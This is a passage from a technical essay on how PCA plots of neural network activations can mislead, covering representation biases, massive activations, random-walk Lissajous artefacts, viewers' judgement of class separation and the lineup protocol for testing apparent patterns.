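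In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) used the value of each feature to predict the network's activations just before the output. The easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in those activations, and the hard one explained about 5%. In the plot of PC1 and PC2, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and each cluster contained both values of the hard feature. When the researchers kept only two components of the activations, the network's outputs were still perfectly accurate for the easy feature, but they were no better than chance for the hard one until at least four components were kept.

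The gap comes partly from the order in which the network learns the features. A network normally learns the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance along it keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had more variance.

The rest arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. To report whether exactly one of X and Y is true, it can check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. It can also check for "X but not Y" and "Y but not X" and combine the results. These methods produce different intermediate values, and no linear map turns one set into the other. A network can use several such methods at once, which spreads the variance over more dimensions and leaves less of it along the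 direction of the final answer.

To count this hidden variance, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from every combination of the four digits behind the hard feature. This alone did not close the gap. When they also trained on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and the hard feature sometimes accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one. Learning order and the variety of possible solutions therefore explain most of the bias together, but neither does so alone.

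This variety also makes networks differ from one another. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) compared networks by the distances between each network's activations for every pair of inputs. In some cases, networks that had learned only hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks that had learned easy features of the same inputs, even though the hard-feature networks all computed the same thing.

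The bias is common but not universal. It also appeared in transformers and image classifiers, and features that were rare in the training data also had less variance. But in ResNets, one type of image classifier, an object's shape had more variance than its colour, although the networks learned colour first. In small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, the hard feature had slightly more variance.

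Poulis and colleagues found that truth accounted for a much smaller share of the variance for sums than for the locations of cities. The same explanation could apply here, since arithmetic may well be harder to compute. But the sums and the city statements also differ in how much else varies, so the measurements can't separate the two explanations.

### Remedies and what they destroy

The simplest remedy is to drop the offending tokens, using the length of their vectors to identify them if position is not a reliable guide. In Qwen3 8B, Delisle and Tan removed activations more than five times as long as the median. This was only 0.8% of the data, but PC1's share at layer 7 fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. The cutoff needs checking at each layer. At layer 30, ten times the median worked about as well as five, but twenty times removed nothing. Filtering also discards whatever the dropped tokens encode.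 Marks and Tegmark read whether a statement was true from the activations at its final punctuation mark, a kind of token that such a filter may remove.

Another option is to keep every token and subtract its component along PC1. Delisle and Tan do this before training sparse autoencoders, partly because PC1 otherwise makes many of the most important learned features differ between seeds. In a plot, subtracting PC1 can also remove the class difference if PC1 contains it. In the five-input example, removing PC1 deletes the first coordinate, and no straight line can then separate A and C from B and D. Dropping E instead would have restored the cross. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, PC1 separated true from false, so removing it would have removed that separation.

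Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, as Harley and colleagues did, keeps any single dimension from dominating. But it gives more weight to dimensions that hardly vary, and their variation may be mostly noise. It also does little to reduce the effect of a single outlier. E raises the standard deviation of the first coordinate to 400, so after the division, A to D differ by at most 0.025 in that coordinate.

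Ning and colleagues suggest scaling every vector to the same length. This stops massive tokens from lying far from everything else, but it removes any information in the lengths. It also shrinks all the ordinary values in a massive token's vector to almost nothing, so it would be a poor choice for comparing full stops. Whitening gives every component the same variance, so PCA can't rank them, and a plot of the "first two" would be arbitrary.

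Some remedies target a known distraction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeated the test with "banana" and "shed", but first grouped the activations into clusters and normalised each cluster separately. PC1 then separated the activations by right answer instead of by added word. But normalising would have removed the difference between the classes if a cluster had coincided with a class.

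Averaging is more common. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) averaged a model's activations over many games before running PCA, because differences between games would otherwise obscure the changes from round to round. Averaging also removes most of the spread within each group, so the plot does not show d′. Two averages can be far apart even if the inputs behind them overlap heavily. The same caution applies to the character averages that Lu and colleagues plotted.

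Plotting later components removes nothing from the data. Ning and colleagues reduced their data to six dimensions and plotted all 15 pairs. This would have helped with the hard feature in the basic experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, which appeared soon after the first two components. But when Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on more easy features, the hard one moved to later components. The number of plots also grows quickly, with 1,225 pairs for 50 components. A difference spread thinly over many components would not be clear in any of them.

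### Whether high-variance directions matter

A direction with 97% of the variance may be important to the network, so removing it to tidy a plot could discard the main finding. There is good evidence that massive activations are important. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. In the layers after massive activations appear, most attention goes to the tokens that have them, and these tokens add a nearly constant amount to the other tokens' vectors.

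But setting the same values to their averages instead hardly changed performance. The network depends on the large values being present, but not on how they vary from one text to another. They occur in both true and false statements, so PC1 can be essential to the model and still be useless for telling true statements from false ones. Removing PC1 from a copy of the activations for a plot doesn't change the network.

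Models differ in how much they depend on these values. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Setting the values to zero raised Mistral 7B's perplexity from 5 to 26 million, but Phi-4's only from 6.1 to 6.2. They found no reliable way to predict which models would fail.

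Training a model differently can also avoid most of the effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without an extra normalisation step after each block. The largest activation was 520 with the step and 3,818 without it, and perplexity was slightly better with it, at 9.8 instead of 10.1. Attention concentrated on a few tokens about as often in both models.

Lampinen and colleagues tested more directly whether variance tracks importance. For each feature in the network with one easy and one hard feature, they took the difference between the activations predicted with the feature present and with it absent, then added multiples of that difference to the network's activations. Pushing along the easy feature's direction reversed all the network's answers about that feature and none about the hard one. Pushing along the hard feature's direction did the opposite,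 unless the push was extremely large. The hard feature had about a tenth of the easy one's variance, but a smaller push was enough to reverse the network's answers about it.

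## Patterns that PCA produces from data without structure

Massive activations, prompt formats and easy features are real properties of the data, but PCA can also turn pure noise into a smooth curve that seems to have a direction and a turning point. This happens when the data points are ordered and each one resembles the one before it, as a token's activations do from one layer to the next.

### A random walk, step by step

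In a random walk, each step is random and independent of earlier steps. A random walk in two dimensions looks like a tangle, but one in thousands of dimensions looks like a neat arch when plotted on its first two principal components.

For example, suppose a point starts at the origin of a four-dimensional space and takes four steps of length 1, each at right angles to the others.

| Steps taken | Position | PC1 | PC2 |
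|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.97 | 0.44 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.54 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.97 | 0.44 |

No step continues in the direction of an earlier one, yet PC1 increases at every step, while PC2 falls until halfway and then returns to where it began. The two components account for 65% and 18% of the variance. A reader of the plot might wrongly conclude that one property of the system grows steadily while another declines and recovers.

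Long random walks in high-dimensional spaces behave nearly the same way, because two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 0.016. Moore and Ahmed (2017) analyzed PCA on such walks in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*. Let the walk have n positions, and let its steps ξ₁, ξ₂, … have an average squared length of 1.

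1. Each position is a cumulative sum: xₜ = ξ₁ + … + ξₜ.
2. Subtract the average position from every xₜ, and make an n-by-n table of the dot products between the centred positions. Apart from a constant factor, this table has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix. Each of its eigenvectors lists the coordinates of all n positions on one component, up to scale.
3. Because the steps are nearly perpendicular, the table is almost the same for every walk. Its inverse (leaving aside the constant list, which centring removes) turns a list u into the list 2uₜ − uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₊₁, with u₁ − u₂ and uₙ − uₙ₋₁ at the two ends.
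4. The cosine uₜ = cos(πk(t − ½)/n) satisfies uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₊₁ = 2cos(πk/n)uₜ, and it fits the ends as well. The inverse therefore just multiplies it by 2 − 2cos(πk/n), so it is an eigenvector for each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
5. The matching eigenvalue of the table is λₖ = 1/(2 − 2cos(πk/n)), which is close to n²/(π²k²) when k is much smaller than n.
6. All the eigenvalues together sum to (n² − 1)/6. Dividing by this total gives the variance share of component k:

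share of component k ≈ 6/(π²k²)

The first three components therefore have about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, and the first twelve together have 95%, although the walk has no preferred direction. In simulations by Moore and Ahmed, PC1's average share was about the same in walks with far fewer dimensions, but it varied more from one walk to the next. The smooth shape needs more dimensions, and a five-dimensional walk still looks ragged on its first two components.

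Each component traces a cosine over time, so plotting one against another gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. PC1 completes half a cycle over the walk, and PC2 completes a full one. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, PC2 is a quadratic function of PC1, and plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola. PC3 against PC1 gives an S-shaped cubic, and PC3 against PC2 gives a curve that crosses itself.

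The parabola bends because the squared distance between two positions in the walk is about equal to the number of steps between them. The start, midpoint and end therefore form a right-angled triangle, with the right angle at the midpoint. PC1 separates the start from the end, and PC2 separates the midpoint from both. The midpoint really does lie off the line between the ends, but it does so in every such walk, whatever the steps were.

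### Comparison with real training

In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved that projections of a random walk onto pairs of its principal components are Lissajous curves when the walk has many steps and far more dimensions than steps. The steps can come from any distribution with zero mean and finite covariance, provided they vary in many more directions than there are steps. In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the predicted and actual coordinates generally differed by less than the thickness of the plotted lines.

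They also analyzed random walks that are closer to neural network training. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, doesn't change each component's share of the variance in a very long walk, but it increases the first components' shares in a shorter one. If the steps have a consistent average direction, PC1 aligns with that direction, and the remaining components behave like those of a walk without it. So even when PC1 reflects real progress, a bend along PC2 may not mean anything.

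Another variant pulls the point towards a centre by a fraction α of its distance at every step. For small α, the point at first moves like an ordinary random walk, but after roughly 1/(2α) steps the pull balances the noise, and the point wanders around the surface of a sphere. With 1,000 steps, the Lissajous curves were intact when α was 0.0001, visibly distorted at 0.001 and unrecognisable at 0.1. The curves depend on each position being correlated with the one before. When α is 1, the positions are independent, and all components have the same expected variance.

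To compare with real training, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein ran PCA on the weights, not the activations, of two image classifiers, a linear model and ResNet-50-v2. They recorded the weights at every step during stretches at the beginning, middle and end of training. ResNet-50-v2 has about 25 million weights, so they first projected these at random into 30,000 dimensions to make the calculation feasible.

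In the middle of training, the plots for ResNet-50-v2 looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that PC1 had more variance and the ends of the parabola turned slightly outwards. The variance shares matched those of a walk with a strong drift in one direction. The linear model's looked more like those of the walk with a pull towards a centre. For both models, the resemblance to a plain random walk weakened later in training.

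ResNet-50-v2 learned to classify 71% of the validation images correctly. But a random walk, which learns nothing, produces nearly the same curves, so the curves alone are no evidence of organised learning.

### Smoothness and shifts in time

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that PCA also produces oscillating components without random steps, from signals that are merely smooth or that are copies of one another shifted in time. Here each data point is a whole recording, and its coordinates are the signal's values at successive moments, so the components themselves are waves over time.

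Konstantin (2012) demonstrated the second case by making 1,000 copies of one random signal, shifting each by a random amount and running PCA on the result. The leading components were sine and cosine waves, although the original signal was not a wave. If every shift is equally likely and the end of the signal wraps round to the start, the covariance between values at two times depends only on the interval between them. The eigenvectors of any such covariance matrix are sines and cosines.

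Small differences in timing are enough to add principal components. If a signal f(t) arrives a short time δ late, the recording is approximately f(t) − δf′(t), where f′ is the rate of change of f. After centring, recordings with different delays vary mainly along f′. When f is a single bump, f′ is a wave with one peak and one trough, and the next term in the approximation adds another component with more bends. Williams, in *Time-warped Principal Components Analysis of Neural Data*, calls these "illusory dimensions" and reports the problem in recordings from animals' nerve cells. Something similar could happen with language models if a researcher aligns responses by token position but the models reach the answer a few tokens earlier in some responses than in others.

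*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, adds an example that doesn't involve time. It shows three two-dimensional datasets with the same principal components: a single normally distributed cloud, a mixture of several such clouds, and a line that traces the outline of a dinosaur. PCA uses only the mean and the covariance, so it cannot distinguish datasets that share both. The dinosaur is obvious to anyone who looks at the points, so the example shows the risk of interpreting directions and variance shares without them.

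This problem arose in other fields before machine learning. hardmath123 recalls in *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* that Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues found periodic patterns when they applied PCA to human genetic data in a 1994 book. They interpreted gradients and waves on their maps as traces of particular migrations, but later work found that these closely resembled the sinusoids that PCA tends to produce from spatial data, where neighbouring populations are similar.

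### Misread curves

Two researchers studying networks trained on modular addition made this mistake. They were using a sampler that takes noisy steps through the weights around a trained solution, and all their large-scale measurements indicated that the sampler was stable and unbiased. But when they plotted its path on the first two principal components, they saw strange, regular curves. They concluded that the sampler must be drifting along hidden directions that did not affect the other measurements. One of them later ran PCA on simulated random walks and saw similar shapes.

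The same researcher warned about plots of activations ordered by layer, having seen others interpret the curves as one behaviour that develops steadily with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and then returns to its starting level. The first two cosines have these same shapes. Since each transformer layer adds to a token's running vector, the activation at a given layer is a cumulative sum. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, which gives 33 points if the plot includes the input embedding. If the layers' outputs were perpendicular and of equal length, PC1 and PC2 would account for 61% and 15% of the variance, and PC2 would reverse direction at layer 16.

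Real layers don't meet these conditions exactly, because their outputs differ in size and depend on what earlier layers computed. The curve for a real model could therefore be lopsided even if the model has no distinct phases of processing.

### When a turning point is real

A reply to this warning argued that such patterns can also be dismissed too readily. If a process develops in stages, PC1 may track how far it has developed, advancing quickly when the system changes quickly. PC2 would then reverse direction near the midpoint of development, which may be far from the midpoint in time. This argument was only partly proved, but the pattern had appeared in a few systems.

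Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied one such system in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. Each training prompt used one of M fixed rules. When M was between 16 and 128, the models first approached ridge regression, a general method that works for any rule, and then specialised in the rules from their training data.

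Carroll and colleagues collected each model's predictions at 2,203 times during training and ran PCA on all the models together. With small M, the paths went straight to the specialised solution. As M increased, they bent further towards the point for ridge regression before turning away. The researchers had not used that point to compute the components.

They note that a turn like this could be an artefact of PCA and say they take it seriously only because a separate measurement supports it. The models' error on new rules reached its minimum when PC2 turned, around step 2,600 for M = 16 and step 14,700 for M = 128, in runs of 150,000 steps. A random walk would not explain why the turn coincides with the lowest error on new rules across models.

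The shape of the plot still depended on which checkpoints the researchers used. Equally spaced checkpoints gave noticeably different curves from logarithmically spaced ones, which are concentrated early in training. The path's agreement with the error is therefore better evidence than its exact shape.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) includes a similar check, with a control. It applied PCA to several language models' prediction errors over training. The models' paths pivoted in the same window in which they abruptly became better at using earlier text. The exception was a one-layer model, which showed neither the pivot nor the improvement. One-layer models cannot form induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it before. If the pivot were only an effect of running PCA on ordered data, the one-layer model's path should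 have pivoted too.

### Tests for ordered data

Researchers who simulate proteins have a standard score for how closely a component resembles random diffusion. GROMACS's *Covariance analysis*, part of the documentation for a simulation program, defines the cosine content of component k as

(2/T) (∫ cos(kπt/T) pₖ(t) dt)² / ∫ pₖ(t)² dt

where pₖ(t) is the coordinate at time t and both integrals run from 0 to T, the length of the simulation. A perfect cosine scores 1. Schultze (2021) describes the score as a powerful criterion: the closer a path is to a cosine, the less it reveals about the protein's actual dynamics. But the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry cautions that a high score doesn't make the direction itself meaningless. It shows that the simulation has not run long enough to settle.

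Cosine content is also a poor test of whether PC1 reflects steady progress. A coordinate that rises linearly has a cosine content of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986, so movement in a constant direction scores almost as high as pure diffusion.

Distances in the full space distinguish a random walk from steady movement in one direction better than PCA plots do. In a random walk, the average squared distance between points is proportional to the number of steps between them. In steady movement, it is proportional to the square of that number. Earlier maps had represented the evolution of an influenza virus in two dimensions, but Moore and Ahmed used the random-walk relationship to argue that this evolution was unlikely to be a random walk in fewer than ten dimensions.

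They also suggest computing the components from the first half of a path and applying them to the second. In a simulated walk that moved equally in 100 dimensions, PC1 accounted for most of the variance in the first half. When they applied the same components to short stretches of the second half, all the components had about the same variance. When 14 of the 100 dimensions did vary more than the rest, the method detected the difference. A real stage that occurs only once might fail this test, because its direction may not have much variance in the other half.

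A simulated random walk with the same step lengths as the real data gives a direct comparison. A permutation test that shuffles values independently within each dimension destroys the dependence between successive points, so even a pure random walk would appear to have significant structure.

To see how classes differ along an ordered path, it helps to remove what they share. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) analysed recordings from 832 neurons in monkeys comparing two vibrations. The ordinary principal components mostly captured changes over time, and they mixed information about the vibrations with information about the monkeys' decisions. Demixed PCA first separates the average response at each moment from the parts that depend on the vibration or the decision, then finds components for each part.

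For activations ordered by layer, the simplest equivalent is to subtract the average over all classes at each layer. This removes a curve that every class follows. But the difference between two classes also accumulates from layer to layer, so the remaining activations can still trace a Lissajous curve.

### Which activation plots are exposed

The risk is greatest when a single plot follows an activation through successive layers or one input through successive training checkpoints, because each point on these paths builds on the last. The risk is lower when each layer has its own plot, as in the PCA plots where Liang and colleagues saw correct and incorrect solutions separate with depth, because the points within each plot are different solutions in no particular order.

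Plots ordered by token position are prone to the same problem for a slightly different reason. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context and have similar position vectors, so their activations tend to be similar, even though each activation is not the previous one plus a step. *Density estimation with LLMs* (2024) tracks a language model's estimate of a probability distribution as the prompt supplies more data, and finds that the estimates follow low-dimensional paths. The paper uses a variant of PCA designed for probability distributions, so the 6/(π²k²) formula does not apply directly. But each estimate draws on nearly the same data as the one before, so a low-dimensional path would be unsurprising even without a simple learning process behind it.

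The spirals and the helix that researchers found in position vectors also come from ordered data, and smoothness alone may explain part of their shape. But smoothness would not easily explain a curve that winds many times at one frequency, because smooth data usually have most of their variance at the lowest frequencies.

Most of the plots discussed so far, such as those of true and false statements or correct and incorrect answers, show unordered inputs. Independent points lack the dependence on earlier points that produces a Lissajous curve, so an arch in such a plot needs another explanation. Chance can still make small classes look separated, which is one reason to hide a real plot among plots of null data before judging it.

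Inputs can also have an order that the researcher did not intend to study. If the prompts mention the years from 1900 to 1999, and the activations change gradually from one year to the next, PCA may arrange the activations in an arch, whatever order the researcher ran the prompts in. The arch would be good evidence that the model represents nearby years similarly, but not that it has a second feature distinguishing the middle of the century from both ends.

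## How people judge separation in scatterplots

Even when a PCA plot includes the class difference, viewers still have to judge by eye how well the classes separate. In experiments, viewers agree with one another fairly well, but they respond to more than the distance between the classes. They can also see separation in random data. Statisticians have developed a test for this in which viewers try to pick out the real plot from plots of random data.

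### Two expert viewers

In *A Taxonomy of Visual Cluster Separation Factors*, Sedlmair, Tatu and colleagues (2012) compared numerical scores of class separation with the judgement of two of the paper's authors. The team reduced 75 datasets, 31 real and 44 synthetic, to fewer dimensions using PCA, an outlier-tolerant version of PCA, multidimensional scaling and t-SNE. They displayed the results as two-dimensional plots, three-dimensional plots and grids of plots showing several pairs of dimensions. The two viewers each inspected all 816 displays.

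One score measured how many points lay closer to their own class mean than to any other. The other divided the plot into cells and measured how much each cell mixed the classes. At least one viewer objected to the first score in 49% of the displays and to the second in 51%. For the real datasets, the figures were 68% and 65%. Most of the failures were high scores for classes that did not look separate. These rates would be lower if a failure required both viewers to object.

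The viewers also noted what made classes easier or harder to tell apart. Sedlmair and colleagues sorted these factors into four groups.

| Group | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Number of points and the area they cover | A few classes with many points are easier to see than many classes with few points |
| Point distance | Density, clumps and outliers | A large, sparse class can overshadow a small, dense one |
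| Shape | Round or narrow, straight or curved | The mean of a narrow, curved class can lie outside its points, which misleads scores that use means |
| Position | Overlap, and whether one class surrounds another | A class in the middle of others is harder to identify |

Colouring each class differently let the viewers identify clusters that touched without overlapping. Without colour, they would have needed a gap between them. Two equally large, normally distributed clouds with the same spread merge into a single hump unless d′ is more than 2. At a d′ of 2, a straight line classifies 84% of the points correctly, so colouring the dots can reveal a difference that their arrangement alone does not.

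### Larger groups of viewers

Icke and Rosenberg (2012), in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, asked 20 people with graduate training to rate 40 scatterplots from very good to very bad. The plots came from four datasets with two to nine classes. Each plot showed two of the original measurements, such as two chemical properties of a wine, rather than principal components. The researchers then tested how well ten automatic measures predicted the median ratings.

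The best single predictor of the ratings was the performance of a linear classifier that used only the two plotted dimensions. It explained 55% of the variation, while the two worst measures explained 7% and 3%. The best measure depended on the dataset. One that compares the gaps between classes with the widths of the classes explained 81% of the variation for wines but only 13% for olive oils, where some classes had outliers or formed several clumps. A weighted combination of six measures explained 86% across all the plots, although 40 plots is a small sample for fitting seven parameters.

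These ratings roughly matched how well a classifier could separate the classes using the same two dimensions. This suggests that the viewers judged the plots reasonably well, but neither they nor the classifier had information about the dimensions the plots left out.

Bae, Fujiwara and colleagues ran a larger experiment in *Uncovering How Scatterplot Features Skew Visual Class Separation* (2025). They assembled 6,947 plots, most of which they made by applying ten projection methods to public datasets, and selected 294 that covered a wide range of shapes, densities and sizes. Each plot had one blue class and one orange class. They made 600 pairs from these plots and asked online workers which plot in each pair had the more separated colours. They analysed the answers of 150 people, who judged 60 pairs each, so every pair received 15 votes.

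The winning plot led by 9.7 votes on average, a split of about 12 to 3. Random guessing would have given an average lead of about 3.1. However, viewers split 8 to 7 on some pairs. Bae and colleagues had chosen pairs that differed markedly in particular features, so viewers might agree less about plots that look more alike, such as plots of a model before and after fine-tuning.

They then compared the votes with the separation measure that had performed best in earlier research, which is based on whether neighbouring points belong to the same class. Its scores agreed with 67.6% of the votes. Because the viewers disagreed with one another, even always predicting the majority's choice would have matched only about 82%.

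Bae and colleagues also combined 26 features of the plots into a formula, which was right for 84.2% of the pairs not used to fit it. They report this as 16.6 percentage points better than the older measure. But 84.2% is above the 82% limit for individual votes, so it appears to be based on majority choices and is not directly comparable with that limit.

The feature that best predicted the votes on its own was closely related to d′. It compares the distance between the class means with the spread within the classes, along the best direction in the plot. Its correlation with the votes was about 0.5 in absolute value, so it explained only about a quarter of the variation. Of the 26 features in the formula, 14 measured a property of a single class, such as how elongated it was.

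Plots with fewer points tended to look more separated. In pairs that differed mainly in density, elongation and the number of points per class, the number of points correlated at −0.64 with the votes. The experiment did not vary the number of points alone, so it doesn't prove that plotting fewer activations makes a model's classes look further apart. Still, anyone comparing two plots should use the same number of points in both.

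All three studies used general datasets, on subjects such as tumours, wine and spam, and none tested how people read plots of network activations. Activation plots often have the properties that affected these viewers. For example, a massive activation can squeeze the other points into a corner, and a model's wrong answers may form a small class among many right ones. These properties probably also affect how people read activation plots, but the percentages may differ.

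### The lineup protocol

Agreement among viewers does not show that a pattern is more than chance, because they may all see the same accidental pattern. Buja, Cook and colleagues, in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, introduced a test for this in 2009. Their lineup protocol works like a police lineup:

1. Choose a null, such as the assumption that the labels have nothing to do with the positions of the points.
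2. Generate 19 datasets for which the null is true, and plot each in the same way as the real data.
3. Put the real plot in a random place among the 19 null plots.
4. Ask someone who has not seen the real plot which of the 20 is most different from the others.

If the null hypothesis is true, nothing distinguishes the real plot from the other 19, so a viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing it. A correct choice by one viewer therefore gives p = 0.05. With fewer plots, a correct choice by one viewer is weaker evidence. *Map Line-ups* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with six maps of cancer deaths in Texas, one of them real, where someone who guesses will find the real map one time in six.

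More viewers can provide stronger evidence. If K people judge a lineup of m plots independently, and x of them choose the real plot, the p-value is the probability that at least x would choose it by chance:

p = Σ (from i = x to K) C(K, i) (1/m)ⁱ (1 − 1/m)ᴷ⁻ⁱ

C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i viewers out of K. Cook (2015), in *Data Visualization*, a set of lecture slides, gives values for lineups of 20 plots, including these:

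| Viewers | Correct choices | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0975 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0073 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0226 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0012 |

One correct choice out of two is weaker evidence than one out of one, because two people have two chances to guess right.

The formula exaggerates the evidence if all the viewers see the same 19 null plots. One of these may happen to look striking and draw votes from the real plot, or they may all look dull and make an ordinary real plot stand out. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2014) describes a test of whether the results of the 2012 US presidential election were consistent with the final polls. Of 72 viewers, 12 chose the plot of the real results. The formula gives a p-value of about 0.0002, but the paper reports 0.0077 after adjusting for the shared plots. *Inference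 for Lineups* (Graphics Group @ ISU, 2020) presents another calculation that allows for some null plots being more eye-catching than others.

Viewers can do about as well as conventional statistical tests. *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, compared the two on simulated data. Viewers detected large effects more often than the conventional tests did, and did better when contaminated data violated the tests' assumptions. The 2014 paper combined ten online experiments and found that skill varied substantially from person to person. Practice made people faster but no more accurate, and age, gender and education had little effect. The variation in skill is a reason to use several viewers instead of relying on one colleague.

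### Separation in random groups

A lineup exposed a false discovery about paper wasps. *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations* (Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues, 2015) re-examined published measurements of gene activity that seemed to separate types of wasp. Cook describes a version with 48 wasps, 12 of each of four types, and 40 measurements per wasp. The researchers used LDA, which uses the type labels, to find the two-dimensional projection that best separated the types.

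The real plot looked no different from plots in which the researchers had assigned the types at random. The apparent separation came from having so few points in so many dimensions. A projection that uses the labels can combine small accidental differences between the groups across all dimensions. This example had slightly fewer dimensions than wasps, so the problem can arise even before dimensions outnumber samples.

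A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two classes of n points each contain only noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of p independent dimensions. In one dimension, the difference between the two sample means has variance 2/n. Over all the dimensions, the squared distance between the means adds up to about 2p/n. Along the line joining the means, the apparent separation is therefore

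d′ ≈ √(2p/n)

With 15 points per class and 100 dimensions, d′ is about 3.7. With 200 points per class and 4,096 dimensions, it is about 6.4, and the plot would show two clouds with a wide gap. New points from the same source would not separate along this direction. Real activations do not vary equally and independently in every dimension, which usually makes the separation along this direction smaller. But LDA can also find a direction with less spread within the classes. When there are at least as many dimensions as points, it can usually find one along which all the points of each class coincide.

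Chance differences can also hide a real one. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues added up the absolute differences between the means of two groups of 15 points across all dimensions. Noise contributes about 0.29 per dimension. If the groups really differ by six standard deviations in one dimension, the total rises by about 5.7, however many dimensions there are. That rise stands out with 100 dimensions, where noise alone gives a total of about 29 with a standard deviation of 2.2. With 1,000 dimensions, the noise total is about 291 and its standard deviation is 7, so the rise is smaller than the usual chance variation. The researchers used this calculation to choose how many dimensions to include in an experiment with online viewers.

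A PCA plot is much less prone to false separation, because PCA does not use the labels. The formula applies with p = 2 once PC1 and PC2 are rescaled to the same variance. With 200 points per class, chance alone produces a d′ of about 0.14, which is too small to see. With 15 points per class, it produces about 0.5, which might look like a slight shift.

Labels can influence the result if a researcher colours the plots for 32 layers by class, tries several pairs of components and publishes the plot with the clearest separation. This selection favours plots in which the classes are further apart by chance.

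### A lineup for activations

Suppose a researcher has a PCA plot of 200 true and 200 false statements. To make the null plots, the researcher shuffles the labels 19 times, keeping 200 of each, and recolours the points each time. PCA ignores the labels, so all 20 plots have the same points in the same places and differ only in how the points are coloured. The researcher then asks people who have not seen the original plot which of the 20 shows the most separation.

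The shuffling should preserve any grouping in the data. In an example comparing boys' and girls' mathematics scores, Cook shuffles gender only within each country. Similarly, if a dataset contains a true and a false version of each statement, the researcher should randomly choose whether to swap the labels within each pair. An unrestricted shuffle could give both versions the same label, which never happens in the real data.

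For the null plots, the researcher should also repeat every step that used the real labels, using the shuffled labels instead. If they chose the clearest of 32 layers, they need to search for the clearest layer again for each shuffle, so the positions of the dots will differ between plots. If LDA produced the projection, they have to rerun it for each shuffle, because a projection fitted to the real labels would unfairly favor them. Drawing the points in random order, as Bae and colleagues did, also helps keep one class from covering the other.

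Someone who has already seen the real plot can't take part in the lineup, but can still use a second procedure that Cook describes, the Rorschach protocol. Viewers look at many null plots, which show data with no structure, to learn how much apparent structure chance produces.

A correct choice in the activation lineup is evidence that the labels are related to the points' positions, but it doesn't show why. Viewers might be picking up a difference in length, for example. Shuffled labels would be the wrong null for a path across layers, since random walks also produce smooth curves.

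A lineup also cannot detect structure that the projection has removed. In the earlier example, where PC1 and PC2 each had a variance of 500σ², the plot showed both classes as one cloud, although a probe could separate them. Shuffling the colours leaves them mixed in much the same way, so viewers would find the real plot about one time in 20, and adding more viewers would not help.

Viewers may also miss a small difference in the plot. With 1,000 points in each class, a d′ of 0.3 is nearly seven times its standard error, so a numerical permutation test would detect it easily, but the clouds would overlap almost completely. When a researcher knows which difference to look for, a numerical test usually takes less effort and is more sensitive. A lineup is more useful when nobody has specified the pattern in advance, because viewers can notice a shape or cluster that the researcher had not thought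 to measure.

### The case for looking

*Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a 2024 Anthropic essay by Olah and Jermyn, argues that looking at rich data should be central to interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Researchers in an established science often know which hypotheses to compare and which measurements distinguish them, but interpretability researchers are still working out which hypotheses to consider, and a single number helps little with that.

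The essay's main example is Robert Hooke's discovery of cells. Hooke didn't need a significance test to conclude that what he saw under the microscope was real, because the pattern was too complex to be noise and a flaw in the microscope could not have produced it. Olah and Jermyn call this kind of evidence the "signal of structure". They argue that it can be convincing even when cherry-picked, since Hooke's observation would still be convincing if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting things first.

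Few PCA plots of two classes meet this standard. Two separate coloured clouds form a simple pattern, which small samples, a search through many layers or a difference in prompt length could produce. The curves in PCA plots of random walks are more striking, but PCA itself creates them, so they fail the essay's other condition. Olah and Jermyn give a similar warning about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output. These maps can look highly structured because the original image is highly structured.

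In the plot by Lu and colleagues, PC1 ran from fantastical characters to professional ones. That order would be hard to get by chance, although people are good at finding a theme in a list after they have seen it. Three different models produced a similar order, which makes chance an even less likely explanation.

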